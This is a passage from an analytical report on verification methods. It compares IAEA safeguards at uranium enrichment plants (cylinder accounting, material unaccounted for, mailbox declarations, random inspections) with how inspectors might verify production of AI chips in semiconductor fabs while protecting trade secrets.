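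Fixed routes and panels would not have stopped him, because his employer gave him the documents. Also, the safeguards agreement for the Euratom states did not come into force until February 1977, more than a year after he left.

The next serious loss followed the same pattern. In the late 1980s, Karl-Heinz Schaab and other German specialists who had worked for a Urenco contractor sold centrifuge designs and components to Iraq. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

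There is no publicly known case of an IAEA or Euratom inspector passing on centrifuge technology. During the Resende dispute, ElBaradei said that the IAEA inspected enrichment plants in many countries "without revealing any industrial secrets", as Primo and colleagues quote him, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A government that discovered a leak might also keep quiet about it to avoid revealing what had leaked. And inspectors have always worked under the restrictions described above, so the absence of known leaks doesn't show what would happen without those restrictions.

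Inspections have leaked other kinds of information. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, run by a body separate from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of harbouring spies. Kuperman and colleagues quote the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who claimed in 2012 that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He offered no proof, but a government that fears an attack has reason to worry about what inspectors learn of a site's layout, even if parts such as bearings are covered.

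Judging by this record, employees and contractors who handle drawings are a much greater danger to centrifuge secrets than visitors who see the outside of a casing.

### What an inspector would see in a fab

No fab admits inspectors of this kind, so what follows is inferred from how fabs work. Fab owners would have to protect more kinds of information than enrichment plant operators do, and some of it belongs to other companies.

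| What the inspector examines | What it could reveal | Whose secret it is | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of a machine | Type and number of machines, and so the fab's capacity | The foundry's | Fixed route |
| Screens and machine logs | Temperatures, gases, timings and other recipe settings | The foundry's and the equipment maker's | Blank screens, no copies of logs |
| A lot's movements over several weeks | The order of the process steps | The foundry's | Record only where each lot is now |
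| A list of lots by product | The size of each customer's order | The customer's | Code numbers, with the key under joint seal |
| Masks or the pattern on a wafer | The chip's design | The customer's | Comparison on site with a sealed reference |

Fixed inspection routes should protect trade secrets well in chip fabs. Rival fabs buy their lithography machines from the same supplier, so the machines look much the same, and their settings are not visible from the aisle. Engineers from equipment makers already work beside these machines under confidentiality agreements. An inspector who counts machines and reads serial numbers would learn something about capacity, but far less than from a week of the machines' logs, which is a good reason to prefer physical visits to data access.

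Protecting trade secrets also complicates one of the more promising ways to find undeclared lots. Scanners on the overhead track could detect a pod that is missing from the foundry's list. But if the inspectorate kept the readings, it could follow a lot from machine to machine and reconstruct much of the process. To prevent this, the scanners would have to check each pod's identity against the list and then discard the reading, or keep it in a form that only a joint investigation could open. Inspectors would lose the history that might show how an undeclared lot got onto the track.

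A fab could also use covers more freely than a centrifuge plant in some places. Inspectors could accept covers that hide only information, such as a cover over a control screen displaying a recipe. They would need to open anything that could hold a wafer, including a locked cabinet large enough for a pod, because 27 pods, the earlier estimate of a significant quantity of AI chips, would fit in a small storeroom.

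A special accounting area around the whole clean room would keep inspectors away from everything secret. They would count blank wafers going in, and finished and scrapped wafers coming out. The foundry would also have to account for the many wafers it uses for tests and calibration. The count could support a limit on total production, but it would not show whether the chips were AI processors or phone chips.

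### Identifying a chip without learning its design

A black-box arrangement works for uranium because inspectors can examine the product without learning anything about the machine that made it. A wafer, however, contains the chip design, which is a trade secret. That design belongs to the foundry's customer, so an agreement on AI chips would have to bind the design companies directly or require governments to override their contracts with the foundry.

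Some checks would expose few trade secrets. An inspector could measure the outline of a chip without seeing its circuits, and a chip close to the 860-square-millimetre limit would deserve attention. But some network and server chips are also very large, and a designer can divide an AI processor into smaller pieces that share a package. Size is therefore useful mainly for choosing which lots to examine more closely.

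Inspectors could check chips more closely by borrowing the practice of keeping reference photographs at the plant. The designer would deposit an image of each declared chip in a jointly sealed container. During a visit, an inspector would choose a wafer, and a microscope that both sides had examined would compare it with the image and display only whether they matched. A match would prove that the wafer carried the declared design. At least a few people would still have to study the design once to establish that it was what the customer claimed.

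Delaying the examination of chips might help protect their designs. A centrifuge's owner can keep its design secret for decades, but once a chip is on sale, rivals can buy one, strip it down layer by layer and photograph it. Keeping the general layout secret is therefore most valuable before launch, so inspectors could seal a few sample chips at the fab and examine them after the product goes on sale. If that took six months, they would miss the three-month detection goal suggested earlier, so the delay would suit a treaty meant to deter cheating better than one meant to stop it. It would also fail for chips that a company or government makes for its own use and never sells.

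If the foundry is allowed to hide both the design and the finished chip indefinitely, inspectors cannot detect a prohibited product made under a false name, however often they visit.

### Export controls and the choice of inspectors

Governments guard centrifuge designs for security reasons, and they have a similar but weaker worry about leading-edge chipmaking. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all restrict exports of the relevant equipment or know-how. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. An inspector from a restricted country might therefore need a licence to look at a machine.

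Such limits make sense under an agreement on AI chips, because inspectors who carried process knowledge to a country outside the agreement would help it build fabs that nobody inspects. But that knowledge is of little use without the machines it was developed for, and a country that cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines cannot simply follow TSMC's instructions. A leak would most likely benefit an established competitor with similar equipment, so the commercial risk is greater than at an enrichment plant and the security risk is probably smaller.

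The known leaks of chipmaking secrets resemble Khan's, which relied on insider access, more than anything an inspector has done. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, with obtaining secrets of the 2-nanometre process from former colleagues who had access to them.

An inspectorate for fabs would find it harder to recruit than the IAEA does. Most people who can recognise an unusual process step have worked for one of the few companies concerned, and may want to work for another. Governments would reasonably ask for the right to refuse inspectors, and for a ban of several years on former inspectors joining a competitor. If every government used that right freely, the remaining inspectors might know too little about chips to notice anything unusual.

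## Balancing the uranium accounts

Inspectors at an enrichment plant do most of their work among the uranium cylinders, away from the centrifuges. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so all the uranium that enters a plant, including the uranium-235, must either leave or still be there. Inspectors who know what is in the feed, product and tails cylinders can check the totals for both uranium and uranium-235 without seeing a centrifuge. INFCIRC/153 gives this accounting priority over seals and cameras.

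### What a cylinder contains

For each cylinder, the operator needs the weight of the uranium hexafluoride, the share of it that is uranium, and the enrichment. Staff find the weight by weighing the full cylinder and subtracting its recorded empty weight. Uranium makes up 67.6 per cent of the pure compound, so a feed cylinder containing 12.5 tonnes of it holds about 8.45 tonnes of uranium and, at natural enrichment, about 60 kilograms of uranium-235.

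Errors in measuring enrichment affect the uranium-235 account more than errors in weighing. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives 0.01 per cent as an achievable error for the best scales that weigh heavy cylinders. For a 15-tonne cylinder, that is 1.5 kilograms, or about 7 grams of uranium-235. The corresponding figure for a laboratory analysis of natural uranium's isotopes is 0.14 per cent, or 84 grams of uranium-235 in the same cylinder, about twelve times as much.

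Inspectors usually prefer to use the operator's own scales, which are the most accurate available. But an operator could adjust a scale to read high, so that a cylinder with uranium missing still appeared full. To guard against this, inspectors can keep certified weights at the plant under an IAEA seal and ask the staff to weigh them. Without the seal, the operator could swap the weights for lighter ones that would show the certified values on the altered scale.

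Inspectors can weigh a full cylinder on an accurate scale and still miss a false weight for the empty cylinder. If the operator understates the empty weight of a product cylinder by 100 kilograms, 100 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride can be missing without changing the calculated net weight. At 5 per cent enrichment, that amount contains 3.4 kilograms of uranium-235, so doing the same with 23 cylinders would yield a significant quantity (SQ). Plants recertify their cylinders from time to time and may revise the empty weights, and inspectors can check them then.

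Inspectors can measure the enrichment by holding a gamma-ray detector against the cylinder. They also measure the thickness of the steel wall with ultrasound, because the wall absorbs some of the radiation. Laboratory analysis is far more accurate, but staff have to draw a sample, store it under seal and ship it abroad, and the result can take months.

### Choosing what to measure

The cost of laboratory samples shapes the inspection plan. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan for a 3,000 tSWU/year plant that handles 1,610 cylinders annually. To have a 50% chance of detecting the loss of an SQ, inspectors weigh 406 of the cylinders, measure 297 of those with portable detectors and take laboratory samples from the other 109.

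Half of the 100 tails cylinders in this plan need a laboratory sample, but only 14 of the 103 product cylinders do. Tails contain so little uranium-235 that a portable detector's random error is about 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for product. Laboratory analysis has a random error of 0.5 per cent for tails and 0.1 per cent for product.

A commonly cited aim is to have the whole flow available for verification and to check at least 20 per cent of it. Availability matters more than the percentage, because if the plant could ship some product before inspectors could select it, a cheating operator would send the falsely declared cylinders out that way. The 1983 settlement therefore let inspectors verify feed before the plant used it, and product and tails before they left.

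If every cylinder has a 20 per cent chance of selection, inspectors have a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one of two false ones. Two emptied feed cylinders are enough for an SQ, so 20 per cent is better treated as a minimum. The plan for the 3,000 tSWU plant covers about 32 per cent of the feed cylinders and 29 per cent of the product cylinders. It covers only 16 per cent of the tails cylinders, because each holds much less uranium-235 and an operator would have to tamper with more of them.

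At interim inspections, inspectors update the accounts. They start with the last stock they verified, add receipts and subtract shipments, and compare the entries with shipping papers and weighing records. Then they select cylinders and look for them in the store. This check would miss a cylinder that arrives and leaves between two visits, unless the operator declares it and holds it long enough for inspectors to come.

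### Taking stock while the plant runs

Once a year, the operator counts all the uranium on the site and inspectors verify the result. The centrifuges keep running during the count, so the contents of any cylinder connected to them change by the hour. The IAEA's guide for plant designers describes one solution, in which staff replace the connected cylinders with others that inspectors have already verified. The disconnected cylinders can then be weighed.

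The gas inside the centrifuges is a small part of a plant's uranium account. Walker and Goldston assume that each centrifuge holds roughly 10 grams of uranium and the pipes around it another 10. Their 4,000 tSWU plant has 80,000 centrifuges, so it contains about 1.6 tonnes, while more than 5,000 tonnes pass through it in a year. Most of the gas is at low enrichment, so it probably contains some 20 kilograms of uranium-235. If the operator misjudged that figure by half, the account would change by only 10 kilograms. Much of that error would cancel, because the gas counts in both the opening and the closing stock. Inspectors can therefore balance the account without looking inside the cascade hall.

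Uranium deposits inside the equipment also make the accounts harder to balance. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with air that leaks into the pipes and leaves a solid behind, and the fresh metal in a new plant also takes up some uranium. This uranium is still on site, but it counts as a loss until somebody measures it, so a new plant may have a shortage in its early years even if nobody has taken any.

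An operator trying to hide a shortage might borrow cylinders from another site for the week of the count, or present the same cylinder twice. Inspectors look for borrowed material and often set up temporary cameras near the feed and withdrawal stations. They also seal cylinders they have verified, so that in later years they need only check the seals. This is still a large job for tails, which a plant may store for decades. Durst and colleagues report that inspectors replace hundreds of seals during a single inventory, and that the IAEA has proposed sealing cylinders in groups.

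### Material unaccounted for

After the count, the operator compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose that a plant starts the year with 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 37,000, ships 36,500 and finds 5,470 at the end. Its MUF is 30 kilograms. A positive figure is an apparent loss, and a negative one an apparent gain. MUF is almost never zero at an enrichment plant, because every term comes from measurements. To judge whether 30 kilograms is suspicious, inspectors need the standard error of MUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent,

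σMUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing).

Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of cylinders, since some readings are too high and others too low. A systematic error, such as one caused by a slightly wrong calibration standard, shifts every reading in the same direction, so systematic errors make up most of the total measurement error at a large plant.

The IAEA's glossary gives 0.2 per cent as the expected uncertainty in closing the balance at a uranium enrichment plant, the lowest figure for any type of plant that handles nuclear material in bulk. To see what this means in kilograms, take a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tSWU a year that makes 5 per cent product and leaves 0.25 per cent in the tails. Because both uranium and uranium-235 must balance, each tonne of product requires 10.304 tonnes of natural feed and leaves 9.304 tonnes of tails. The formula for separative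 work then gives

2.650 + (9.304 × 5.959) − (10.304 × 4.869) = 7.92 tSWU for each tonne of product.

Dividing 4,000 by 7.92 gives the plant's yearly output, about 505 tonnes.

| Stream | Uranium a year | Enrichment | Uranium-235 a year | Cylinders (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5,202 t | 0.711% | 36.98 t | 620 |
| Product | 505 t | 5% | 25.24 t | 330 |
| Tails | 4,697 t | 0.25% | 11.74 t | 560 |

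A standard error of 0.2 per cent in the 36.98 tonnes of uranium-235 that enter the plant is 74 kilograms, almost exactly one SQ of LEU. Boyer and colleagues found the same for the feed of their 3,000 tSWU plant. Judging by its cylinders, that plant uses about as much feed as the larger plant here, probably because it leaves more uranium-235 in the tails.

They report that the IAEA treats two standard errors as the limit of ordinary error and three as a sign of diversion. In this example, the thresholds are 148 and 222 kilograms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of crossing each threshold are as follows.

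| Uranium-235 removed in a year | Chance that MUF exceeds 148 kg | Chance that MUF exceeds 222 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
| 75 kg (1 SQ) | 16% | 2% |
| 150 kg (2 SQ) | 51% | 17% |
| 225 kg (3 SQ) | 85% | 52% |
| 300 kg (4 SQ) | 98% | 85% |

An operator who removed one SQ would have about a 2 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, so accounts alone cannot rule out a diversion of that size in a plant this large.

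The accounts could be much more conclusive when governments settled the inspection approach in 1983. That approach set visit frequencies for plants of up to about 1,000 tSWU a year. At that capacity, with the same relative error, one standard error is about 18.5 kilograms, and the loss of an SQ has an 85 per cent chance of crossing the higher threshold. The accounts have become less conclusive because plants have grown while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed the same.

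### Is 0.2 per cent still the right figure?

The figure may be too pessimistic. The IAEA notes that it dates from the 1970s, reflects what operators could achieve then, and has never been revised. In a rough recalculation using the agency's 2022 values, the systematic errors for scales, uranium content and isotopes come to 41.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in the feed, 18.5 in the product and 13.2 in the tails. If these errors are independent, the standard error is about 47 kilograms and the alarm threshold falls to about 140 kilograms, which is still nearly two SQ.

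This improvement depends on good samples of the tails. The same tables allow another 1 per cent for error in sampling depleted uranium hexafluoride, with a warning about gas drawn from cylinders whose contents have not been mixed. One per cent of the uranium-235 in the tails is 117 kilograms. If this error were systematic, it would raise the total to about 127 kilograms, well above the old figure. Operators have a commercial reason to mix and sample the product carefully, because customers care about its enrichment, but they probably have less reason to do the same for the tails.

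According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA may recheck cylinders and look for uranium in the cascade hall, the chemical traps and the waste when MUF, or its running total over several years, approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If the figure stays at or above 75 kilograms, the agency can declare an anomaly and report it to its Board. But a plant that diverted nothing and had a standard error of 74 kilograms would still reach 75, as a loss or a gain, in about three years out of ten. Either large plants measure better than the old standard or the IAEA uses a good deal of judgement before it declares an anomaly, and probably both are true.

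The running total is useful against an operator who takes a little uranium every year, because the thefts add up while random errors partly cancel. It is less useful if the plant has a constant calibration error, which also adds up.

An operator can also keep MUF near zero by falsifying the closing stock, for example by recording a partly emptied cylinder as full. The operator's figures will then differ from the inspectors' measurements. Inspectors scale up the differences in their sample to the whole stock to get a statistic called D. Subtracting D from MUF gives the inspectors' estimate of how much uranium is missing, wherever the operator tried to hide the loss. This estimate also includes the inspectors' measurement errors, which are large when most of the measurements come from portable detectors.

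### The separative work balance

MUF cannot reveal undeclared feed, so at some plants the IAEA also compares the declared separative work with the plant's design capacity.

Suppose the example plant declares 480 tonnes of product instead of 505, with feed and tails reduced in proportion. The declared figures account for about 3,800 tSWU, which leaves 200 tSWU unexplained. Some centrifuges may have been idle or under repair. But 200 tSWU could also have made 25 tonnes of unrecorded product, nearly 17 SQ, so inspectors would have good reason to ask about the gap, especially since an honest operator could have used the spare capacity to use less feed.

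Measurement error and ordinary variation in output can hide small amounts. One SQ of 5 per cent product takes about 12 tSWU. If the tails contained 0.2525 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.25, the plant would need about 20 tSWU less for the same product. A 1 per cent error in the tails enrichment could therefore hide more than one SQ. HEU is even harder to detect this way, because turning 5 per cent uranium into an SQ of weapons-grade material takes only 1.2 tSWU, according to an idealised estimate from Walker and Goldston.

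The capacity figure also comes from the operator, who would have a permanent reserve of undeclared capacity if he understated it from the day the plant opened. Comparing the figure with the plant's best months wouldn't expose the understatement if the operator had never declared a month at full output.

### Counting wafers instead of weighing uranium

No inspectorate keeps such accounts for a fab, so this comparison is an inference. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle material in bulk from "item facilities", such as most reactors, where the material stays in discrete units. At an item facility, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A fab is closer to an item facility while its wafers remain whole.

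People can count wafers exactly, which gives fabs an advantage over enrichment plants. If a correct count is one short, a wafer is missing. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month starts 360,000 a year. If its accounts were as uncertain as an enrichment plant's, one standard error would be 720 wafers, slightly more than the 680 suggested earlier as a significant quantity of AI chips.

A foundry could hide diverted wafers in its scrap, much as an enrichment plant could hide diverted uranium in measurement error. Suppose that the fab spoils 3 per cent of its wafers, or 10,800 a year. To hide 680 finished wafers among them, the foundry would have to report a scrap rate of 3.2 per cent, which would not look unusual. The foundry would therefore have to keep its scrap until inspectors had counted it. Inspectors could estimate the number of broken wafers by weighing the fragments, since a whole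 wafer weighs about 130 grams. Fabs often strip test wafers and use them again, so each would need its own identifier to prevent one used five times from being counted as five wafers.

The comparison with uranium fails once a saw cuts the wafer into chips. The uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in the product or the tails, but nothing fixes the number of working chips on a wafer. Only the number of positions is fixed, at around sixty for the largest processors. Inspectors could require the accounts to list every position as either a good chip or a reject, but they would still depend on the foundry to classify each one. That classification is partly a commercial decision, since designers switch off the faulty sections of some chips and sell them as cheaper models.

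If a tenth of the fab's wafers carried a chip covered by an agreement, those wafers would have 2.16 million chip positions a year. The significant quantity given earlier, 28,600 chips, is 1.3 per cent of that. A foundry with a true yield of 70 per cent could report 68.7 per cent and divert about that many chips, and yields can easily change by more than this as a process matures. To check the reported yield, inspectors could retest a random sample of rejects, much as they now analyse their own samples of uranium. They would need the customer's test program, which is also secret.

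In a fab, blank wafers correspond to feed, finished wafers sent for cutting to product, and scrap to tails. The fab's count of finished wafers should exactly match the packaging plant's, whereas the sender's and receiver's measurements of a uranium cylinder normally differ slightly. Inspectors could compare the two counts only if the agreement covered the country where the packaging plant is located. The weak point would be deliveries of blank wafers, which inspectors could check only if the suppliers reported their sales.

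For a capacity check, the nearest equivalent to separative work is probably the number of times wafers pass through the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If each wafer needs 20 passes and a machine averages 120 wafers an hour over the year, the fab's 360,000 wafers need 7.2 million passes, and seven machines can perform about 7.36 million. The spare capacity could process 7,900 more wafers, nearly twelve significant quantities. A comparison with nominal capacity would therefore limit large-scale cheating but miss small amounts, as it does at an enrichment plant.

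Each lithography machine in a fab keeps a record of the wafers it handles, and a cascade hall has no equivalent. If inspectors could trust that record, they could use the actual number of passes instead of the machine's rated capacity. The 680 undeclared wafers would add 13,600 passes. To recognise those passes as extra, inspectors would have to know how many passes each product needs, which foundries treat as confidential, and how many layers the fab had reprinted after mistakes. If the fab reprinted 2 per cent of its layers, that would add 144,000 passes a year, more than ten times as many as the undeclared wafers.

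## Sealed daily declarations and random inspections

If a plant enriches undeclared feed to an ordinary level, both its accounts and its cascade hall can look normal. For example, if inspectors visit in the first week of every month, the operator can connect two undeclared cylinders in the second week and send the product and tails away before the next visit.

In their 2006 study at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Boyer and colleagues counted as many as 17 to 21 inspection visits a year at centrifuge plants, none of which could detect this kind of production. To fix this, they proposed combining two measures. In a mailbox declaration, the operator regularly states what the plant is doing and cannot alter the declaration afterwards. In a short-notice random inspection (SNRI), inspectors arrive on a randomly chosen date with little warning and compare the declaration with what they find.

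### Committing before the inspectors come

Two other Brookhaven researchers, Gordon and Sanborn, had suggested this combination in 1984 for the planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The mailbox can be a tamper-resistant computer at the plant. When staff connect a cylinder, they enter its identification number, station, weight and nominal enrichment, along with the time. They make another entry when they disconnect it. The mailbox should let staff correct mistakes, such as a mistyped weight, but keep the original entry.

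The operator also agrees to keep newly received feed, and product and tails awaiting shipment, on site for a set number of days, called the residence time. When inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox and take the list to the feed and withdrawal stations. They also choose cylinders from storage to weigh and measure.

An operator using an undeclared cylinder has to decide whether to enter it in the mailbox while it is still connected. If he leaves it out, inspectors who come that day will find a cylinder that isn't on the list. If he enters it, the uranium becomes part of the declared accounts, and he has gained nothing. He would prefer to enter it only if inspectors turned up, but the lock prevents him from backdating the entry.

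Staff therefore have to make the entries promptly. If they filed only once each evening, an operator could explain any cylinder found unlisted at midday by saying its entry wasn't due yet. Boyer and colleagues accept daily entries for the weights used in the accounts, but want entries about connected cylinders in nearly real time.

The operator could still disconnect a cylinder after the IAEA announces an inspection and before the inspectors reach the stations. The Brookhaven study proposes video cameras to prevent this. The IAEA could switch them on when it announces the inspection, or run them continuously to check every day how many cylinders are connected. Continuous video could also reveal unusual maintenance work that might disguise an attempt to feed or withdraw uranium by another route. Continuous video seems the better choice, because otherwise an operator could avoid detection by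 connecting undeclared cylinders only at night, when inspectors don't visit.

### What the Brookhaven study calculated

The study's example plant has a capacity of 1,000 tSWU a year and makes product enriched to 5 per cent. Boyer and colleagues first asked how often inspectors would have to visit to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion by checking the declared cylinders. They considered four combinations of visits and residence times.

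| Random inspections a year | Residence time | Length of each inspection | Total inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 36 |

In every row, the number of inspections multiplied by the residence time is about 200, so an operator who wants to hold cylinders for half as long must accept about twice as many inspections. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides. The existing system had 11 interim inspections, one annual inventory and a nominal holding time of 30 days.

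In simplified form, one of the formulas behind these figures is

P ≈ s × N × w/365,

where N is the number of inspections a year, w is the number of days on which an inspection would find a falsified cylinder on site, and s is the chance that inspectors select it. Suppose an operator falsifies two feed cylinders, enough for a significant quantity (SQ). With a 14-day residence time and three-day inspections, w is about 19 days. If s is 70 per cent, 14 inspections give a detection probability of about 51 per cent.

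This calculation slightly overstates the probability for fully random dates, because it assumes that no two inspections fall within the same 19 days. If the IAEA chose every date independently, the probability would be about 40 per cent. It could recover most of the difference by spacing out the inspections, but then the operator could predict them more easily.

Boyer and colleagues then turned to undeclared feed. They assumed that the operator had understated the plant's capacity by 20 per cent and used the hidden part to make extra LEU. This would produce 4.08 kilograms of uranium-235 a day, so an SQ would take 19 days. They also assumed that the operator would stop during the 14-day annual inventory, which leaves 351 days for cheating. The chance that at least one of r random inspections falls while undeclared cylinders are connected is

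P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r.

Thirteen inspections give a 51 per cent chance, and 42 would give a 90 per cent chance. The study recommended 14 random inspections plus the annual inventory. Inspectors could make their unannounced visits to the cascade hall on the same trips, so the total effort would stay about the same or rise slightly.

The result depends heavily on how fast the operator works. At a plant of 3,000 tSWU a year, 20 per cent of capacity could produce an SQ in about a week, and inspectors would need 35 visits for an even chance of detecting this. In *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) similarly estimated that large plants could require 30 to 40 or more random inspections a year. They estimated that the cost and intrusion would then be almost the same as for a resident inspector.

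An operator who hid a smaller share of a large plant's capacity would need longer to make an SQ and would be more likely to face an inspection in that time. But the calculation shows that random inspection works best at small plants, unless instruments monitor the stations between visits.

### Trials and objections

In 1993, IAEA inspectors tested the idea for six months at a Westinghouse fuel factory in the United States. Staff made daily declarations about uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies, and inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. Most of the inspectors came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. Inspectors flying from Vienna may find it harder to arrive at short notice.

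Urenco later held a trial at its enrichment plant in Gronau, Germany, which successfully demonstrated the mailbox concept, according to the Los Alamos paper. A trial with a willing operator can show whether staff can make the entries and inspectors can use them, but it is much weaker evidence of how often inspectors would catch an operator trying to deceive them.

In December 2009, after the trial, Urenco invited 77 delegates, including plant operators, inspectors and government officials, to a conference in Chester, England. Friend reports in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* that they still disagreed about whether inspectors should check the flow of uranium on fixed or random dates. Supporters of random dates argued that their deterrent effect would allow fewer inspections and so save money. Others thought unannounced checks would be "messy, with much wasted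 time on site".

The concern about wasted time is reasonable. Before a scheduled inspection, a plant can arrange for crane drivers, escorts and a free set of scales, and move the chosen cylinders within reach. On a random date, those people may be busy. The Brookhaven plan would limit the disruption by combining separate trips, and most of its extra measurements would use portable detectors, which take less inspection time than collecting samples for a laboratory.

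Delegates also disagreed about whether partial coverage by random visits is worth as much as full coverage by scheduled ones. The answer depends on the type of cheating. If the operator holds every declared cylinder until the monthly inspection, inspectors can check any of them. With 14 random inspections and a two-week hold, a cylinder has slightly less than a 50% chance of being on site for at least one inspection. Monthly inspections are therefore better for checking declared cylinders, but they are very unlikely to find undeclared feed because the operator knows when to stop using it.

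Holding cylinders takes more storage space as plants grow. The Los Alamos paper models a plant with a capacity of 9,000 tSWU a year that handles 5,058 feed, product and tails cylinders annually. A 30-day hold would keep about 416 of them in storage at a time, and a 14-day hold about 194. Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven described the shorter hold as a benefit for operators. They noted that the IAEA had already made extra visits when operators needed to ship product before the next scheduled inspection.

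Urenco judges such trials partly by whether they would help its own operations or reduce the burden of inspections, according to the abstract of Veldhof (2014), *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO*. Veldhof listed the mailbox among the methods the company had tried, and said that some trials had led to practical use and others were still in development.

### Georges Besse II

Frequent random inspections are inconvenient at Orano's Georges Besse II plant at Tricastin in France because the plant is so large. The IAEA first used monthly inspections there and required the operator to keep cylinders between inspections. In November 2020, it introduced an approach that relies on the plant's own scales. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, by Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, describes how it works.

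Each feed or withdrawal station has a built-in scale. Every ten minutes, the plant sends the readings to a server the inspectorates control. Software adds up the uranium leaving the feed cylinders and compares it with the uranium entering the product and tails cylinders. It makes the same comparison for uranium-235, using the plant's enrichment measurements. An undeclared feed cylinder at one of these stations would lose weight as it emptied, and the software would show an imbalance.

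Continuous weighing also addresses a weakness in the mailbox system. Uranium cylinders did not yet have a unique identification system, so inspectors comparing the stations with the mailbox declarations could confirm only that the right number of cylinders was connected. An operator could replace an emptied declared cylinder with an undeclared one. Continuous weighing would show the second cylinder emptying at the same station.

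Urenco officials at the Chester conference had worried that such readings could reveal proprietary information about how a plant feeds and withdraws uranium. At Georges Besse II, the parties limited how often the operator provides the readings, partly to protect the centrifuge technology. They also installed a one-way link so that malicious code could not enter the plant's systems through it.

The IAEA has suspended the monthly inspections and the requirement to hold cylinders, and cut the person-days it spends on inspections by 60 per cent. Inspectors still verify the inventory once a year, visiting once before and once after. They also verify the design and make unannounced visits, during which they check the feed stations and take samples to confirm that the electronic data are genuine.

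The overall saving is smaller than 60 per cent, because Euratom has kept its effort at the previous level and maintains the shared equipment. If the two inspectorates had started with equal effort, their combined total would have fallen by 30 per cent. Vial and colleagues worked for the IAEA, Euratom and the French authorities, so they were judging their own project. They also wrote after only a few months of use. The scales cannot detect uranium that enters and leaves through hidden connections away from the monitored stations, so inspectors still need to check the pipes.

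### Where random inspection is routine

In December 2005, the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards endorsed a new model approach for enrichment plants that included random inspections and mailboxes (Curtis and Durst 2007, *Inspector's Assessment of the New Model Safeguards Approach for Enrichment Plants*). The IAEA's 2019 guide for plant designers also lists both among the available measures, and notes that together they can achieve the same verification with fewer inspection days.

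Unannounced checks are routine, but random dates have not replaced the monthly timetable everywhere. Vial and colleagues describe checking feed stations against a mailbox during unannounced visits as a traditional measure, but also report that cylinders typically wait for the next scheduled inspection. ABACC reported successful random inspections for 2024, but these took place across Brazil and Argentina, which both have other nuclear plants, so they do not show how often inspectors arrive at random at Resende. Facility attachments are confidential, and no public list shows which enrichment plants have random inspections.

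### A locked list of lots

No foundry files such declarations with an inspectorate, so there is no direct evidence of how they would work at a fab. The mailbox would probably be the easiest part of the system to copy. A foundry's software already records where every lot is and which product it is meant to become, so producing a daily list would take little extra work.

To commit to the list without handing it over, the foundry could send the inspectorate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectorate would receive the list itself only on inspection days, and would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the list. Customers' order sizes would stay secret on other days, provided the foundry added random data to the file so that nobody could test guesses against the hash.

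Fabs also have a natural residence time, since an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to make. Three random visits a year would therefore give a better than even chance of arriving while a particular undeclared lot was in progress. At the Brookhaven plant, the same chance required 13 visits. To recognise the lot, inspectors would have to choose pods in the fab and look for them on the list. If they instead chose lots from the list and went to find them, they could discover that a listed lot was missing, but they would never come across an unlisted one.

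Suppose the list contains 3,600 lots in progress, and the foundry runs 28 undeclared lots a year, slightly more than the 27 suggested earlier as a significant quantity. About seven would be in the fab at any time. The formula used for emptied feed cylinders gives a random sample of 100 of the 3,607 pods an 18 per cent chance of including at least one undeclared lot, and a sample of 340 a 50 per cent chance. Twelve visits a year with 100 checks each would have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one.

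If each undeclared pod carried the identity of a declared lot, inspectors would notice the duplicate only when their sample included both pods. With 340 checks, the chance of detection would fall from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent, so scanning every pod would work much better than enlarging the sample.

Only examining the wafer or the finished chip would expose a product name that was false from the start. The locked declaration would still be useful in that case, because the foundry could not claim that it had merely been late in updating the name.

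Undeclared lots would not require extra holding time, since they spend so long in production. Finished wafers might, if inspectors wanted to count them or test rejected chips before the packaging plant cut up the wafers. The fab in the earlier example makes 36,000 covered wafers a year. If the foundry charges $20,000 for each, a 14-day hold would delay about 1,400 wafers worth $28 million at any given time. At an 8 per cent cost of capital, this would cost about $2.2 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of the foundry's annual revenue from covered wafers.

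The customer would probably object more strongly than the foundry. With 42 good chips on each wafer and two chips in each processor, the waiting wafers could supply about 29,000 processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, the rule would initially delay roughly $870 million of sales by two weeks, and it would delay every later product launch by the same amount. Unlike enriched uranium, AI processors lose value if a competitor releases a faster one during the wait.

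A shorter hold would reduce these losses but require more inspections. If the foundry accepted a hold of only five days, about 40 random inspections a year would be needed, based on the trade-off in the Brookhaven study. It might then be cheaper to keep an inspector at the fab.

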